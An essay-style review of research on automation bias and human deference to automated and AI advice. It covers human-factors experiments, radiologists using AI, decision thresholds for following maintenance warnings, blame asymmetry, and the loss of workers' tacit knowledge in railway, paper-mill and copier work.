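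People who have seen a diagnostic aid fail in one way don't seem to become more alert to other kinds of failure. Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, trained 24 students on a similar simulation. During training, the aid failed to report two of the ten faults for half of the students, while the other half were only told that it could fail. When the aid later missed a fault, 18 percent of the first group overlooked it, compared with 80 percent of the second. But when the aid gave a wrong diagnosis, about three quarters of the students followed it, in roughly equal numbers from both groups. The paper also describes an earlier experiment in which students who had seen wrong diagnoses in training checked later diagnoses more thoroughly, but were no more watchful when the aid reported no fault.

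A maintenance manager who shows new technicians a few false alarms therefore shouldn't expect them to get better at noticing failures that come without a warning. It isn't clear that the false alarms would help much either. Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. The students' results suggest that this is true of instructions but too pessimistic about experience, since Manzey and colleagues had warned everyone and only those who had seen a failure were largely protected. But when He and colleagues gave their participants practice in spotting fake hotel reviews, it made them rely on a system too little. Extra checking took only a few clicks in the life-support task, so the students could hardly overdo it, but a maintenance crew could if it reacted to one false alarm by dismantling every suspect machine.

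### Radiologists, doctors and AI

Researchers have run similar experiments on medical professionals. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious an image looks. Each image came with a suggestion, supposedly from an AI system, that the researchers had chosen themselves. The first ten suggestions were correct. Of the remaining 40, 12 were wrong.

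| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

Radiologists at all levels of experience did about equally well when the suggestion was correct. When it was wrong, the most experienced did about twice as well as the rest, but still misclassified more than half of the images. Every image came with a suggestion, so the experiment compares the effects of correct and wrong suggestions but doesn't show how the radiologists would have done without any.

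Because the AI in the mammography study was imaginary, the result is evidence about readers and not about how good AI was in 2023. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025), in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, used a real system, GPT-4o, which newer models have since overtaken. They gave six written cases to 44 doctors in Pakistan who had each taken 20 hours of AI training, including how to evaluate its output critically. The doctors could consult the chatbot's recommendations or ignore them. Half received unaltered recommendations, and the other half received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. The first group scored 85 percent for diagnostic reasoning and the second scored 73 percent.

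This drop is smaller than the radiologists', partly because half of the second group's cases had no planted errors. Written cases also give a doctor more to question than a single category on a scale does. But the training had covered this danger and didn't remove it. A better model would make fewer such errors, but the experiment can't show whether doctors would then catch a larger or smaller share of them.

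None of this means that AI usually makes clinicians worse. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (Strong, Rogers and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 140 studies and counted 121 with favourable results. It warns against reading that figure as an estimate of the benefit, because the studies measured such different things. Most measured performance on single tasks over a short period. Of the 57 that measured trust, 41 relied mainly on asking people about it, and Skitka's results with students are a reason to treat such answers with caution.

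### Silence taken as health

Errors of omission are harder to study than errors of commission, because nothing happens to prompt a decision. Someone who uses software to help find cancers on X-ray images sees marks on suspicious areas, and may assume that an unmarked image is clear. Alberdi et al. (2009) use this case to trace how people with computer support come to miss things, even when the tool only gives advice they can ignore. Operators in a plant can make the same mistake when a dashboard shows a green light beside each pump that has no warning, because the light means only that no reading has crossed a threshold.

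The absence of a warning should be less reassuring when other evidence suggests that a machine is damaged. Suppose a monitoring system detects 60 percent of damaged gearboxes and never gives false alarms. If one gearbox in 100 is damaged, about 0.4 percent of those without a warning are damaged. Now suppose someone finds a metal fragment in a gearbox's oil, and one in five gearboxes with such a fragment is damaged. If the system gives no warning, the chance of damage is still about 9 percent.

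On 1 April 2009 a Super Puma helicopter, registration G-REDL, crashed into the North Sea, killing all 16 people on board. The UK's Air Accidents Investigation Branch (2011) found that a gear in the main rotor gearbox had broken through metal fatigue. On 25 March, 36 flying hours before the accident, a magnetic detector in the gearbox had caught a metal particle. Engineers took action but did not recognise the particle as a sign that the gear was deteriorating. The existing detection methods gave no further indication of the damage, but this was very weak evidence that the gear was sound. The Branch also found that a ring of magnets inside the gearbox had made the detector less likely to catch debris from that part.

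Engineers responded to the particle found on G-REDL, and the report attributes the outcome to how they interpreted it and to what the equipment could detect, so it would be wrong to cite the accident as a case of complacency or automation bias. It shows that a monitoring system can give no warning while a part is breaking up, and that the system's design can be one of the reasons. A more attentive engineer looking at the same instruments after 25 March would have found no further evidence.

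### How much checking is enough?

Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki, human-factors researchers, raised the main objection to this work in 2000. To call someone complacent, an observer has to know how much checking would have been right. Nobody should verify every reading of a system that is nearly always correct, because checking takes time that could go to other work. A person who checks the right amount will still sometimes miss a failure, so a missed failure doesn't prove that anyone checked too little.

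Skitka's own figures give some support to the objection. The table shows the average number of correct responses. The middle row is the last row minus the first.

| | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| 88 events the aid handled correctly | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| 12 events it missed or got wrong | 5.6 | 11.8 |
| All 100 events | 88.7 | 83.7 |

The aided students did better overall but far worse when the aid failed. If they had behaved the same way with a less reliable aid, their overall advantage would have disappeared once the aid failed in about one event in five. It would also disappear if each of the 12 difficult events mattered more than about 1.8 times as much as an ordinary one. The same behaviour might be worthwhile for a cheap pump with a backup, but it could easily do more harm than good for an aircraft or a large turbine, where an undetected fault can cost many times more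 than an unnecessary inspection.

Bahner and colleagues, and later Manzey and colleagues, tried to answer the objection by working out in advance which readings a student needed to verify each diagnosis. This sets a standard for a complete check but doesn't show that one was worth making every time. Still, the students had been told to check and had little reason to think the clicks were wasted.

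The objection is weakest for the students who looked at everything and still accepted the wrong diagnosis, because they had already made most of the effort of checking and got no benefit from it. Reading carefully also takes effort, so a quick glance may have been a reasonable way to satisfy the instructions while they dealt with their other tasks, but a supervisor who relied on them to catch errors would want to know that they were not really checking. The pilots are also hard to excuse on these grounds, since they said that the fire message alone did not justify a diagnosis.

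Excluding participants whose behaviour seems abnormal can also hide the effect. In one experiment, Zhang and colleagues gave 36 students a shape-sorting task and an aid that was right 82 percent of the time. They excluded four students who were wrong more than half the time on difficult shapes when the aid misled them, on the grounds that such students weren't engaging with the task. That may be true, but someone who follows the aid without looking at the shape is the kind of person that research on automation bias is about.

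### From simulated faults to machines that haven't failed

In all these experiments the researchers knew the right answer. In the cockpit and life-support tasks the participants could have found it too, because accurate gauges clearly contradicted the wrong advice. A technician who gets an early warning about a bearing may have no such gauge. If the vibration trace is ambiguous and the bearing looks sound, a technician who follows the warning hasn't ignored decisive evidence, and the share of people who follow wrong advice in a laboratory can't be assumed to be the same in a plant.

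Mosier, in *Searching for coherence in a correspondence world*, distinguishes correspondence from coherence. A judgement has correspondence if it matches the facts, and coherence if it is consistent with all the available indications. She argues that people in high-technology settings can use coherence to achieve correspondence, though this takes analysis rather than intuition. A technician can't observe next month's failure, but can check whether the temperature, the oil sample and the recent load fit the warning. The experiments mostly measured whether people notice a lack of coherence, and there is no obvious reason why technicians wouldn't miss it too. The method only works if the indications are independent. If a loose sensor feeds both the warning and the graph that the technician opens to check it, the two will agree even when the reading is wrong.

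Manzey and colleagues point out that habits which develop over months or years at work had to develop within hours in their laboratory, and they couldn't tell how this affected the size of the effects they found. Real technicians also know their machines, talk to each other and have often seen a system raise a false alarm, all of which could make them more sceptical than a student with a new aid.

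The students had a large advantage over a maintenance crew, however, because the warning light stayed red after a wrong repair, so they knew about the mistake within a minute or so. Seeing the system fail did the most to protect them. A crew that replaces every suspect part will seldom discover that an alarm was false, so even a poor system can look to them as reliable as the aid that had just made 18 correct diagnoses in a row.

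## The view that deferring is reasonable

A crew that replaces every part the system flags may be making the right decision each time, even if most of the warnings are false. That depends on how likely a breakdown is, how much it would cost and how much the repair costs. A worker who cannot check a warning may still know enough about these three things to act sensibly.

### When a mostly wrong warning is worth following

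Suppose, to use invented figures, that a pump with a warning has a 14 percent chance of failing, that a breakdown would cost $10,000, and that a $1,000 repair would prevent it. Leaving the pump alone would cost the firm an average of $1,400, which is 14 percent of $10,000. Repair is therefore $400 cheaper on average, even though about six warnings in seven are wrong.

More generally, if *p* is the probability of failure, *L* the cost of a breakdown and *C* the cost of a repair, repair is the cheaper choice when

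$$pL > C, \quad \text{or equivalently} \quad p > \frac{C}{L}$$

The repair threshold is the ratio *C/L*, which is 10 percent for this pump. Weather forecasters use the same rule. In *Decisions, decisions…!*, Palmer and Richardson give the example of a precaution that costs a tenth of the loss it would prevent. It is worth taking whenever the forecast probability is above 0.1.

A crew therefore can't decide whether to follow a system from its accuracy alone. The poor system described earlier, which was right 14 times in 100, is worth following at these prices. If a replacement costs $2,000 and a breakdown $5,000, the threshold is 40 percent, and the crew should ignore its warnings.

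Hardly anyone knows the probability precisely, but the worker only needs to know whether it is above or below 10 percent. If a breakdown costs fifty times as much as a repair, the threshold is only 2 percent, and even weak evidence of a fault is enough to justify a repair. But if 3 percent of such pumps fail every month, and a repair would prevent those failures, a threshold of 2 percent justifies repairing all the pumps, with or without a warning. The crew would then be right to follow the system even if it picked pumps at random, so this argument for deferring doesn't show that the system is worth buying.

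The rule also depends on the repair working. If the repair prevents only 70 percent of breakdowns, it saves $980 on average, slightly less than its $1,000 cost. But if the part was due for replacement in a few months, replacing it now costs the firm less than $1,000 extra, because it would soon have spent most of that money anyway.

### What an inspection is worth

Inspecting the pump before repairing it is useful for this decision only if a possible result would change what the worker does. Repairing it without looking first may seem like automation bias even when an inspection would not have been useful.

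Of 1,000 pumps with the same kind of warning, again using invented figures, 140 have developing faults that will cause a breakdown and 860 are sound. An inspection detects 80 percent of developing faults and wrongly flags 10 percent of sound pumps. It therefore misses 28 faulty pumps and clears 774 sound ones, so 802 pumps get a clean result. About 3.5 percent of those 802 will fail, which is below the threshold, so the worker can leave them running.

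If the inspection detects a share *s* of faults and wrongly flags a share *f* of sound pumps, the same calculation is

$$P(\text{failure} \mid \text{clean result}) = \frac{p(1-s)}{p(1-s) + (1-p)(1-f)}$$

Now suppose that the inspection detects only 30 percent of developing faults. It misses 98 of them, and 872 pumps get a clean result. The risk is about 11 percent among those pumps and about 33 percent among the pumps it flags. Both figures are above the threshold, so the worker should repair the pump whatever the inspection finds, and loses nothing by skipping the inspection.

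| | Detects 80% of faults | Detects 30% of faults |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of failure after a clean result | 3.5% | 11.2% |
| Cheaper choice after a clean result | Leave the pump | Repair it |
| Average cost per warning if the crew repairs every pump | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Average cost per warning if the crew repairs only flagged pumps | $478 | $1,108 |

The better inspection saves $522 per warning, so it is worth making if it costs less than that. Stopping the pump and opening it to check may well cost more. Some researchers have tried to make checking cheaper by having the system give its reasons. If the crew believes the weaker inspection and repairs only the pumps it flags, the cost is $108 more per warning than repairing them all. An inspection would have to detect at least 39 percent of the faults to change the decision at these prices.

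Early damage is hard to find, so a worker who gets an early warning can often do only something like the weaker inspection. If the worker has good reason to think the risk is above the threshold, being unable to check the warning is a reason to follow it. That good reason is hard to get, because the 14 percent has to come from a track record that many plants don't have.

The usual definition counts every acceptance of wrong advice as over-reliance, so a crew that repaired all 1,000 pumps would have over-relied on the system 860 times. Guo and colleagues argue that this is a poor definition. They look at cases where a person's own judgement differs from the system's, and compare how often the person follows the system with how often a rational decision-maker would, given the same information. With only the weaker inspection to go on, a rational decision-maker would follow every warning, so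 the crew isn't over-relying. Guo and colleagues also point out a contradiction in earlier research. People who do better with an AI adviser than alone, but worse than the adviser alone, seem to have relied on it too little. Yet researchers who count the errors find that most came from accepting wrong advice, which they classify as relying on it too much.

People who trust their own judgement over the system's can easily do worse. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied judges who decide whether to release defendants on bail. When judges overrode an algorithm's recommendation, 90 percent of them did worse than the algorithm, and most made overrides that were no better than random. Technicians may have more information that the system lacks than judges do, because they can hear and touch the machine. But they would need some evidence of this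 beyond their own confidence.

### The asymmetry of blame

Technicians who want to stay out of trouble also have their own reason to defer. If they dismiss a warning and the pump fails, there is a record of the warning and probably of who dismissed it. Replacing a sound bearing costs the firm $1,000, but nobody is hurt, and usually nobody can tell that the bearing would have lasted.

McLaughlin and Spiess (2022), in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, model a decision-maker who pays an extra, personal penalty for going against a recommendation and turning out to be wrong. The penalty might be an audit or a public outcry. It might also be psychological, if people treat the recommendation as the default and feel a loss more keenly when they have departed from it. In the pump example, a penalty *D* lowers the worker's threshold from *C/L* to

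$$\frac{C}{L + D}$$

If the worker minds the penalty as much as a $10,000 loss, the threshold falls from 10 to 5 percent. At $20,000 it falls to 3.3 percent, just below the 3.5 percent risk that remains when the better inspection finds no fault. The worker will then repair the pump whatever that inspection shows, so the inspection is useless to the worker who would carry it out, although it is worth $522 to the firm. The model also assumes that the worker cares about the firm's money as much as the firm does. A worker who doesn't pay for the parts would have an even lower threshold.

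Hindsight makes the penalty worse. *Error and discrepancy in radiology*, a review of mistakes in reading medical images, quotes the radiologist Leonard Berlin on how hard it is to persuade jurors to excuse a missed abnormality once someone has pointed it out. Plant Services' *How a misdiagnosed bearing exposed gaps in maintenance culture and reliability practices* describes a similar case in maintenance, in which a shaft failed after two technicians had misjudged a bearing. Looking back, the article infers that the bearing was probably noisy, hot or vibrating, and that the technicians missed or dismissed the signs, or never measured them. If a system had issued a warning, an investigator could look it up instead of having to infer the signs after the failure.

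### What mock jurors think of an override

The experiments on blame come from medicine, where a doctor rejecting an AI recommendation raises much the same question as a technician dismissing a warning. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, asked US adults to judge a doctor treating a woman with ovarian cancer. An AI system recommended either the standard dose of a drug or a much larger one, the doctor accepted or rejected the recommendation, and the patient came to harm in every version. Participants rated, from 1 to 7, whether a reasonable doctor could have made the same decision. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, repeated the experiment in 2023 and 2024. They added German adults and German doctors because German courts rely heavily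 on medical experts instead of juries.

Both studies mainly compare accepting a recommendation with rejecting the same one. Tacconelli and colleagues conclude that rejecting it makes a doctor look less reasonable only if the AI had recommended the standard dose. But a doctor who rejects the standard dose in this scenario also gives an unusual one, so participants may have objected to the unusual dose rather than to the rejection. Comparing doctors who gave the same dose is more informative.

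| Dose the doctor gave | AI's advice | US adults, 2020 | US adults, later study | German doctors | German adults |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | For it | 5.77 | 5.45 | 6.03 | 5.24 |
| Standard | Against it | 4.55 | 5.03 | 5.79 | 4.94 |
| Nonstandard | For it | 5.09 | 5.16 | 6.07 | 4.80 |
| Nonstandard | Against it | 3.87 | 4.74 | 5.31 | 4.73 |

Every group gave the doctor a lower average rating when the AI had advised against the dose, even though the treatment and the harm were the same. Among US adults the difference was about 1.2 points in 2020 and 0.4 in the later study. The difference could easily be chance among German doctors for the standard dose and among the German general public for the nonstandard one. Overriding the AI therefore seems to lower the doctor's rating, but not always by much. Overriding a warning in a plant may also break with standard practice, if the written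 procedure is to act on every warning.

The closest case to a dismissed warning is a radiologist who misses something that an AI has found. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment led by Michael Bernstein, in which more than 1,300 members of the public judged radiologists facing lawsuits over missed abnormalities. In one scenario, the radiologist had missed bleeding in a stroke patient's brain. Just over 56 percent of participants sided with the patient when the description mentioned no AI, half did when an AI had also missed the bleeding, and nearly three quarters did when the AI had found it.

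The radiologist made the same mistake in all of these versions, but participants judged it much more harshly when the radiologist had ignored a warning. Agreeing with the AI gave only limited protection, since half of the participants still sided with the patient when both the AI and the radiologist had missed the bleeding. Knowing how often the AI's negative results were wrong made participants more forgiving and reduced that share to a third.

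The same research group later found that the radiologist's procedure also matters. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* reports on 282 mock jurors who read about a radiologist dismissing a correct AI finding. Nearly 75 percent thought the radiologist had failed in their duty when the radiologist had looked at the scan only once, after the AI flagged it, compared with 53 percent when the radiologist had also read it beforehand. The extra reading did not help the patient, because the radiologist missed the bleeding both times. So a technician can benefit from inspecting a pump even when the inspection doesn't help them decide whether to repair it, because they can point to the inspection if the pump fails.

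These experiments have two large gaps. First, participants judged a short written case without hearing opposing experts or deliberating with other jurors, and a technician is more likely to face a manager than a jury. Second, the patient always came to harm, so no participant judged a doctor whose override had turned out well, or one who had ordered a pointless test. The studies support the claim that people blame someone for ignoring a correct warning, but they do not test whether unnecessary caution goes unpunished.

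Tobia and colleagues also distinguish the chance of being blamed if harm occurs from the chance that it occurs. A technician with strong evidence that a pump is sound faces a heavy penalty if it fails, but it probably won't fail. Fear of blame should therefore distort decisions most when the evidence is weak.

### Does fear of blame change what people do?

Jurors' opinions matter here only if workers anticipate them. Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023), in *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, tested this by telling radiologists that an AI's results would be either kept on file or deleted. The radiologists read the same 90 chest X-rays several times and decided which patients needed a follow-up scan. The researchers had made up the AI's results, which wrongly labelled eight X-rays without cancer "abnormal".

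Without AI, the radiologists asked for an unnecessary scan in about 51 percent of these eight cases. With the false result, they did so in 80.5 percent if they thought the result would be deleted and 86 percent if they thought it would stay on file. Keeping the result on file made a difference, but a much smaller one than the false result itself. When the AI wrongly called a cancer "normal", radiologists missed it 33 percent of the time if the result was to stay on file, rather than 27 percent, but this difference could be due to chance. The analysis covered only five radiologists. They knew they were in a study and couldn't get into legal trouble, so it may understate the effect of a real record. Some hospitals keep AI findings permanently on patients' images, according to *Radiologist burnout*.

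*Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* finds that just before they face a competitive election, judges become much more likely to follow a recommendation to detain a high-risk defendant. Afterwards they return to normal. The rate of misconduct by defendants awaiting trial hardly changes, so the extra caution seems to benefit the judges more than the public.

The protection can also work in the other direction. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright (2025) studied bail judges who received recommendations in some cases but not in others. A lenient recommendation increased lenient decisions by 30 to 40 percent in marginal cases. Albright's explanation is that judges have less to lose from a mistake when a recommendation lets them share the responsibility. If technicians respond in the same way, a green light on the dashboard will make them more willing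 to leave alone a machine they have doubts about, because they can say that the system gave no warning.

Evidence from maintenance consists mostly of opinion. Carrier, in *Closing Status Gap Between Maintenance and AI*, says that an uncertain prediction can put a maintenance manager in a no-win position, and that the system then becomes a way to shift blame. Plant Services' *Blame maintenance* (2025) complains that maintenance departments are blamed for breakdowns caused by badly trained operators or poor designs. Neither offers data, but both suggest that maintenance workers have reason to want protection from blame.

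Carrier also gives a reason to doubt that the asymmetry is as strong in a factory as in a hospital. Stopping a machine reduces production, and lost sales show up in the accounts right away, whereas the harm from postponing maintenance is much harder to see. If a technician halts a busy line to replace a bearing that turns out to look perfect, the production manager's loss is obvious. The asymmetry should be strongest for cheap repairs that a crew can make without stopping anything important, and it could disappear or reverse for the machines that earn the most money.

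### The moral crumple zone

Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that when a complex automated system fails, people tend to blame the nearest human operator, even if that person had little control over it. Elish compares the operator to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. The operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology's reputation.

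One of her main examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. Two maintenance workers trying to clear a blocked pipe accidentally cut off the flow of water that carried heat away from the reactor's cooling system. The reactor shut down automatically, as designed, but a relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. Someone had also left the valves that should have let in emergency water closed after a test two days earlier. Nothing in the control room showed this. The operators mistakenly thought there was too much water and switched off the remaining emergency pumps. More than a third of the uranium in the core melted.

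Newspapers blamed human error, and a presidential commission wrote that without human failures the accident would have been a minor incident. Elish agrees that the workers and operators made mistakes, but she objects to blaming only them, because designers had built a control room that gave no direct reading of the water level, and managers had tolerated the faulty pipe for weeks and cut corners on valve testing. The commission also described systemic problems, but people remembered the story of operators who had overridden an automatic safety system.

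This gives a worker a reason not to override anything, but following the system may not protect them from blame either. Elish also discusses the self-driving Uber car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The safety driver had been letting the car drive itself, and when Elish wrote, it was the driver who faced possible criminal charges. A technician who follows a warning and strips down the wrong part may likewise be told that a competent person would have noticed the error. Elish's argument is about people whose responsibility exceeds their control, and they can be blamed whichever way they decide.

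A few famous accidents can't show how often this happens, and people may disagree about how much control an operator had. But the idea covers a situation that the repair threshold leaves out. A firm can tell technicians that they have the final say but give them no way to check the warning and no authority to stop production. If it then punishes them for the outcome, their deference is weak evidence that they believe the system.

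### What widespread caution costs

Even if each worker has good reasons for deferring, the firm may suffer. Suppose it has 1,000 warnings and the better inspection. If fear of blame leads the crew to repair every pump regardless of the result, the firm spends $522,000 more than if the crew had repaired only the flagged ones. In medicine, the harm falls on patients, according to Grayson Baird, one of the researchers behind the mock-juror studies. He says in the Penn State article that patients face extra tests and anxiety because radiologists are reluctant to disagree with AI.

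This is an objection to how firms distribute blame more than to the worker's reasoning. A manager could set the repair threshold in advance and take responsibility for any machine that the crew leaves running below it. The results with mock jurors also suggest that publishing the system's error rate would make an override easier to defend. McLaughlin and Spiess propose changing the system instead. It could recommend the cautious option less often, or show "don't know" when it is least certain, so that nobody has to override it in borderline cases. But withholding a risk estimate discards information, and a plant would find it hard to explain why its system had given no warning about a machine that then injured someone.

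Repairs can also cause breakdowns, as the blocked pipe and the closed valves at Three Mile Island showed. If *q* is the chance that a repair causes a breakdown as expensive as the one it was meant to prevent, the rule becomes

$$p - q > \frac{C}{L}$$

With a 14 percent risk of failure, repairing the pump still makes sense as long as fewer than 4 repairs in 100 go wrong in this way. After a clean result from the weaker inspection, the risk is only about 11 percent, and a 2 percent chance of a botched repair is enough to make leaving the pump the better choice. The weaker inspection then has some value after all. The case for following a warning without checking can therefore depend on how often a crew's own work does damage, which few crews are likely to have measured.

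The most serious objection is that if every crew repairs every pump, the 14 percent figure can go out of date without anyone noticing. Suppose a change of supplier or a retrained model reduces the true figure to 5 percent. Each repair now costs the firm $500 more than it saves, but nothing the crew sees has changed. McLaughlin and Spiess point out that a decision-maker who follows recommendations too closely also reveals less of what they know. A technician who thought the pump sounded fine but repaired it anyway leaves no sign of having doubted the warning.

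The plant could check the figure with the kind of trial described earlier, in which some machines keep running after a warning. But a technician has little reason to start one alone, because the whole plant would benefit from the result while the technician would have to explain every pump that broke down.

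## The view that the machine displaces what workers know

A technician who thinks a pump is fine may be relying on its sound, the feel of its casing, the memory of a similar pump or a colleague's remark. This is evidence, but it is hard to put into a work order. A warning is a number with a date, so a manager can store it, count it and ask a year later what the crew did about it. Some workplace ethnographers think this difference can matter as much as who is right. As a plant comes to rely on warnings, its workers get fewer chances to use what they know, and they find it harder to defend that knowledge when they disagree with the system.

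Researchers call such knowledge tacit, meaning that people can use it but can't put all of it into words. The best evidence of how predictive maintenance affects it comes from a railway. Older studies of paper mills and copier repair, and a newer study of a hospital, describe similar conflicts in work that didn't involve predicting breakdowns.

### A morning with the Zurich crew

Röhl was drinking coffee with the technicians at Zurich's central station when the ticket for the Thalwil switch came in, at about ten to eight. They had just reached the motorway when they had to go back to the station for an urgent fault, and they laughed at the absurdity of it. When they finally got to Thalwil, they found no error message, but they cleaned and oiled the switch anyway because they thought it couldn't do any harm.

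Harry, the veteran who suspected that recent servicing had upset the diagnostic system, thought such systems caused more problems than they solved. He said crews used to have time to maintain the switches properly, and the railway would have done better to hire more people than to buy expensive, unreliable equipment. Röhl points out that the technicians' case rested on correlation alone. They didn't know whether fresh oil could disturb the measurement, or how.

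The way the workers normally do repairs helps explain their suspicion. Trains keep running while the workers are on the tracks, so they can seldom analyse a fault properly. They try a routine remedy, and if the fault goes away, they assume they have found the likely cause. At Thalwil the message had already gone, so cleaning the blades couldn't show whether dirt had been the problem.

Most of the technicians are satisfied once the system reports that a fault has gone, but Harry often isn't. He remembers similar faults in other places, wonders whether they have a common cause, and stays on after his shift to take measurements. His colleagues value him for this.

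### Answering tickets they distrusted

Technicians who doubted the system still had to respond to it. They could put off a minor job, but someone eventually had to attend to every switch it flagged, and a technician who thought it was wrong had to explain why. They had no meeting where they could argue the point with the engineers. According to Röhl, the two groups dealt with each other only through the equipment. Technicians shared their objections in the break room, and these did not go into the ticket system with the error messages.

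The technicians also stopped feeling accountable for the result when the usual remedies seemed to do nothing or to make matters worse, and the tickets became a tiresome duty. They maintain and repair most of their components, so a breakdown may reflect on their own earlier work. For these switches, however, a system that only its developers could inspect determined when maintenance was due. A manager who counted closed tickets would have seen a crew that followed its warnings, and would not have noticed that the technicians no longer felt responsible.

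They had more success disputing another number. The railway's software adds up the minutes of delay each fault causes across all affected trains, and if the total reaches 250, the technicians must write a report. The software automatically assigns the minutes to the department in charge of the broken component. Röhl watched a technician called Matthias correct these entries in a spreadsheet. If the track builders had damaged a switch during night work, he changed the department code from 51, his own, to 53. His department had once been assigned the delay caused by a train driver who wasn't ready.

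Workers can challenge a recorded number if they have a recognised way to do so. The spreadsheet had a code for what Matthias knew had happened on the tracks, but Harry's theory about the oil was much harder to record. The delay figures also reward getting the trains moving quickly, but not spending an evening looking for a common cause.

This makes it hard to say how much of the technicians' detachment came from predictive maintenance. The delay figures encouraged quick fixes, and Harry said that crews had less time for maintenance than before. Either could have made the technicians care less about a switch, even if the diagnostic system had worked perfectly.

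Röhl describes a shift in when the crew used their judgement, and does not conclude that they were losing their skills. He distinguishes the explicit rules built into the system, such as the reference value for the current, from two kinds of practical knowledge. One is routine, such as knowing when and how to oil a blade, and the other is the ability to improvise when, say, a message appears and then vanishes. Technicians had less freedom to decide when a switch needed attention, but they needed more judgement beforehand, to work out which warnings to take seriously, and more afterwards, to explain delays. He thinks their knowledge may be less useful at those moments than when they are standing in front of a faulty switch, so the shift is still a loss in one respect.

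### From the mill floor to the control room

The classic account of machines displacing what workers know is Shoshana Zuboff's *In the Age of the Smart Machine* (1988). She studied workplaces including three paper mills, a bank, an insurance company and a pharmaceutical company, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Computer transformations in the world of workers*.

Krebs (2017), in *Memories of a Dying Industry*, studied Frogmore, a British mill where people can still watch paper being made as it was in mechanised mills a century ago. Without modern instruments or automatic controls, the workers depend on their senses to monitor the machinery, and what they sense is closely tied to what they do next.

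The pulp-mill operators in Zuboff's book had moved from the mill floor to computer screens. *I wouldn't bank on IT*, a critical review of the book, recounts the "crisis of trust" that followed. Operators weren't sure what the symbols meant or what pressing a button had actually done. One engineer explained that when you saw a dash on the screen, you had to picture a room 25 feet square and 24 feet high, full of pulp. Some operators used closed-circuit television to look at the floors they had once walked.

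The cameras let operators check a reading without relying on the same instrument. Workers on the floor can already do this in several ways, including by smell and touch, but in a control room somebody has to decide to pay for any such check. The mill operators were trying to find out what was happening at that moment, which a camera could show, but no camera could have shown them next month's breakdown.

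Zuboff thought computers could add to what workers know as well as take knowledge away. According to Burton-Jones's close reading of Zuboff's book in *What Have we Learned from the Smart Machine?*, computers can automate work, but they can also "informate" it by recording data about it that people can learn from. Operators then need what Zuboff called intellective skills, such as abstract thinking and explicit inference. Kirkus Reviews' notice of the book describes operators who could look up company information that only managers used to see, and managers who tended to block the operators' initiatives or present them as their own.

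If that is right, the operators' knowledge lost status partly because managers had something to protect. Burton-Jones quotes Zuboff on how this can become a circle in which managers limit workers' discretion and workers withdraw because they feel they have none. Without changing the software, a plant could break that circle by letting operators act on what they find in the data.

Zuboff considered her findings highly representative. Her book is one of the most cited in research on information systems, but Burton-Jones found that researchers who cite it have used its theory in a limited and piecemeal way. The number of citations is therefore poor evidence that others have confirmed the theory.

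### Diagnosis by telling a story

According to Books in Progress, Xerox hired the anthropologist Julian Orr in 1979 to provide technical support at its research centre in California, and by 1984 he was studying the company's service technicians, who worked directly on the machines. His book *Talking About Machines* (1996) describes how they solved the most baffling faults by discussing them.

Talking helps because a fault often has a history that a single reading leaves out. Suppose a copier jams only in the afternoon. One technician mentions that the customer keeps the paper by a window, and another remembers a damp storeroom where paper curled. Together they can piece together a story: the sun dries the paper, the sheets curl, and the rollers fail to grip them. This would explain the timing, which a worn roller would not, and they can test it by moving the paper.

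Orr complains in *Lessons from Frankenstein on Technology and Society* that technicians' work is poorly understood and gets little credit, and that employers choose technicians' tools for them. A company that sees only the finished repair can easily miss the conversation between technicians that produced it. If the company buys a system that sends each technician a diagnosis separately, it may unintentionally remove their reason to talk.

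But a story that fits all the known facts may still be wrong, and a group can pass on a mistake as easily as a discovery. The Swiss technicians also exchanged stories about past faults. Röhl describes how these grew into a shared, critical account of the sensors, which spread among people who had had similar trouble. Harry's suspicion might have been valuable local knowledge or a rumour, and his colleagues had no good way to tell which.

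### Three radiology departments

Workers don't always defer to a machine's diagnosis. Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina (2022), in *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments*, studied 40 radiologists at a large US teaching hospital. Over ten months from January 2019, they spent more than 500 hours at the hospital and watched over 1,000 diagnoses. Each of three departments had an AI tool that gave results without reasons. The radiologists made their own judgement first, then looked at the tool's result, and disagreed with it more often than not.

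| | Lung cancer | Breast cancer | Bone age in children |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main evidence | Detailed CT scans | Mammograms | One X-ray of the hand and a textbook |
| What the tool showed | Circles around possible nodules | Marks on suspicious areas | An age in years and months |
| What radiologists usually did when they disagreed | Examined each mark and often changed their judgement | Glanced at the marks and dismissed them | Looked at the X-ray again and kept their own answer |

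When the tool drew a circle they didn't expect, the lung specialists zoomed in, scrolled through the neighbouring slices, adjusted the contrast and looked at earlier scans. One of them considered three circles he hadn't marked himself, rejected one and added the other two to his diagnosis. The specialists never learned why the tool had drawn a circle, but they could find their own reasons to accept or reject it.

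The breast specialists saw more than 100 patients a day and spent under three minutes on each. After years of checking unexplained marks, they were convinced that most weren't worth the time. In the bone-age department, part of the difficulty was that the tool gave answers such as 11 years and 8 months, while the textbook has only one standard picture for each year of age. One radiologist remarked that she couldn't explain how she knew it was 8 months if anyone asked, and looking at the X-ray again would give her no new information.

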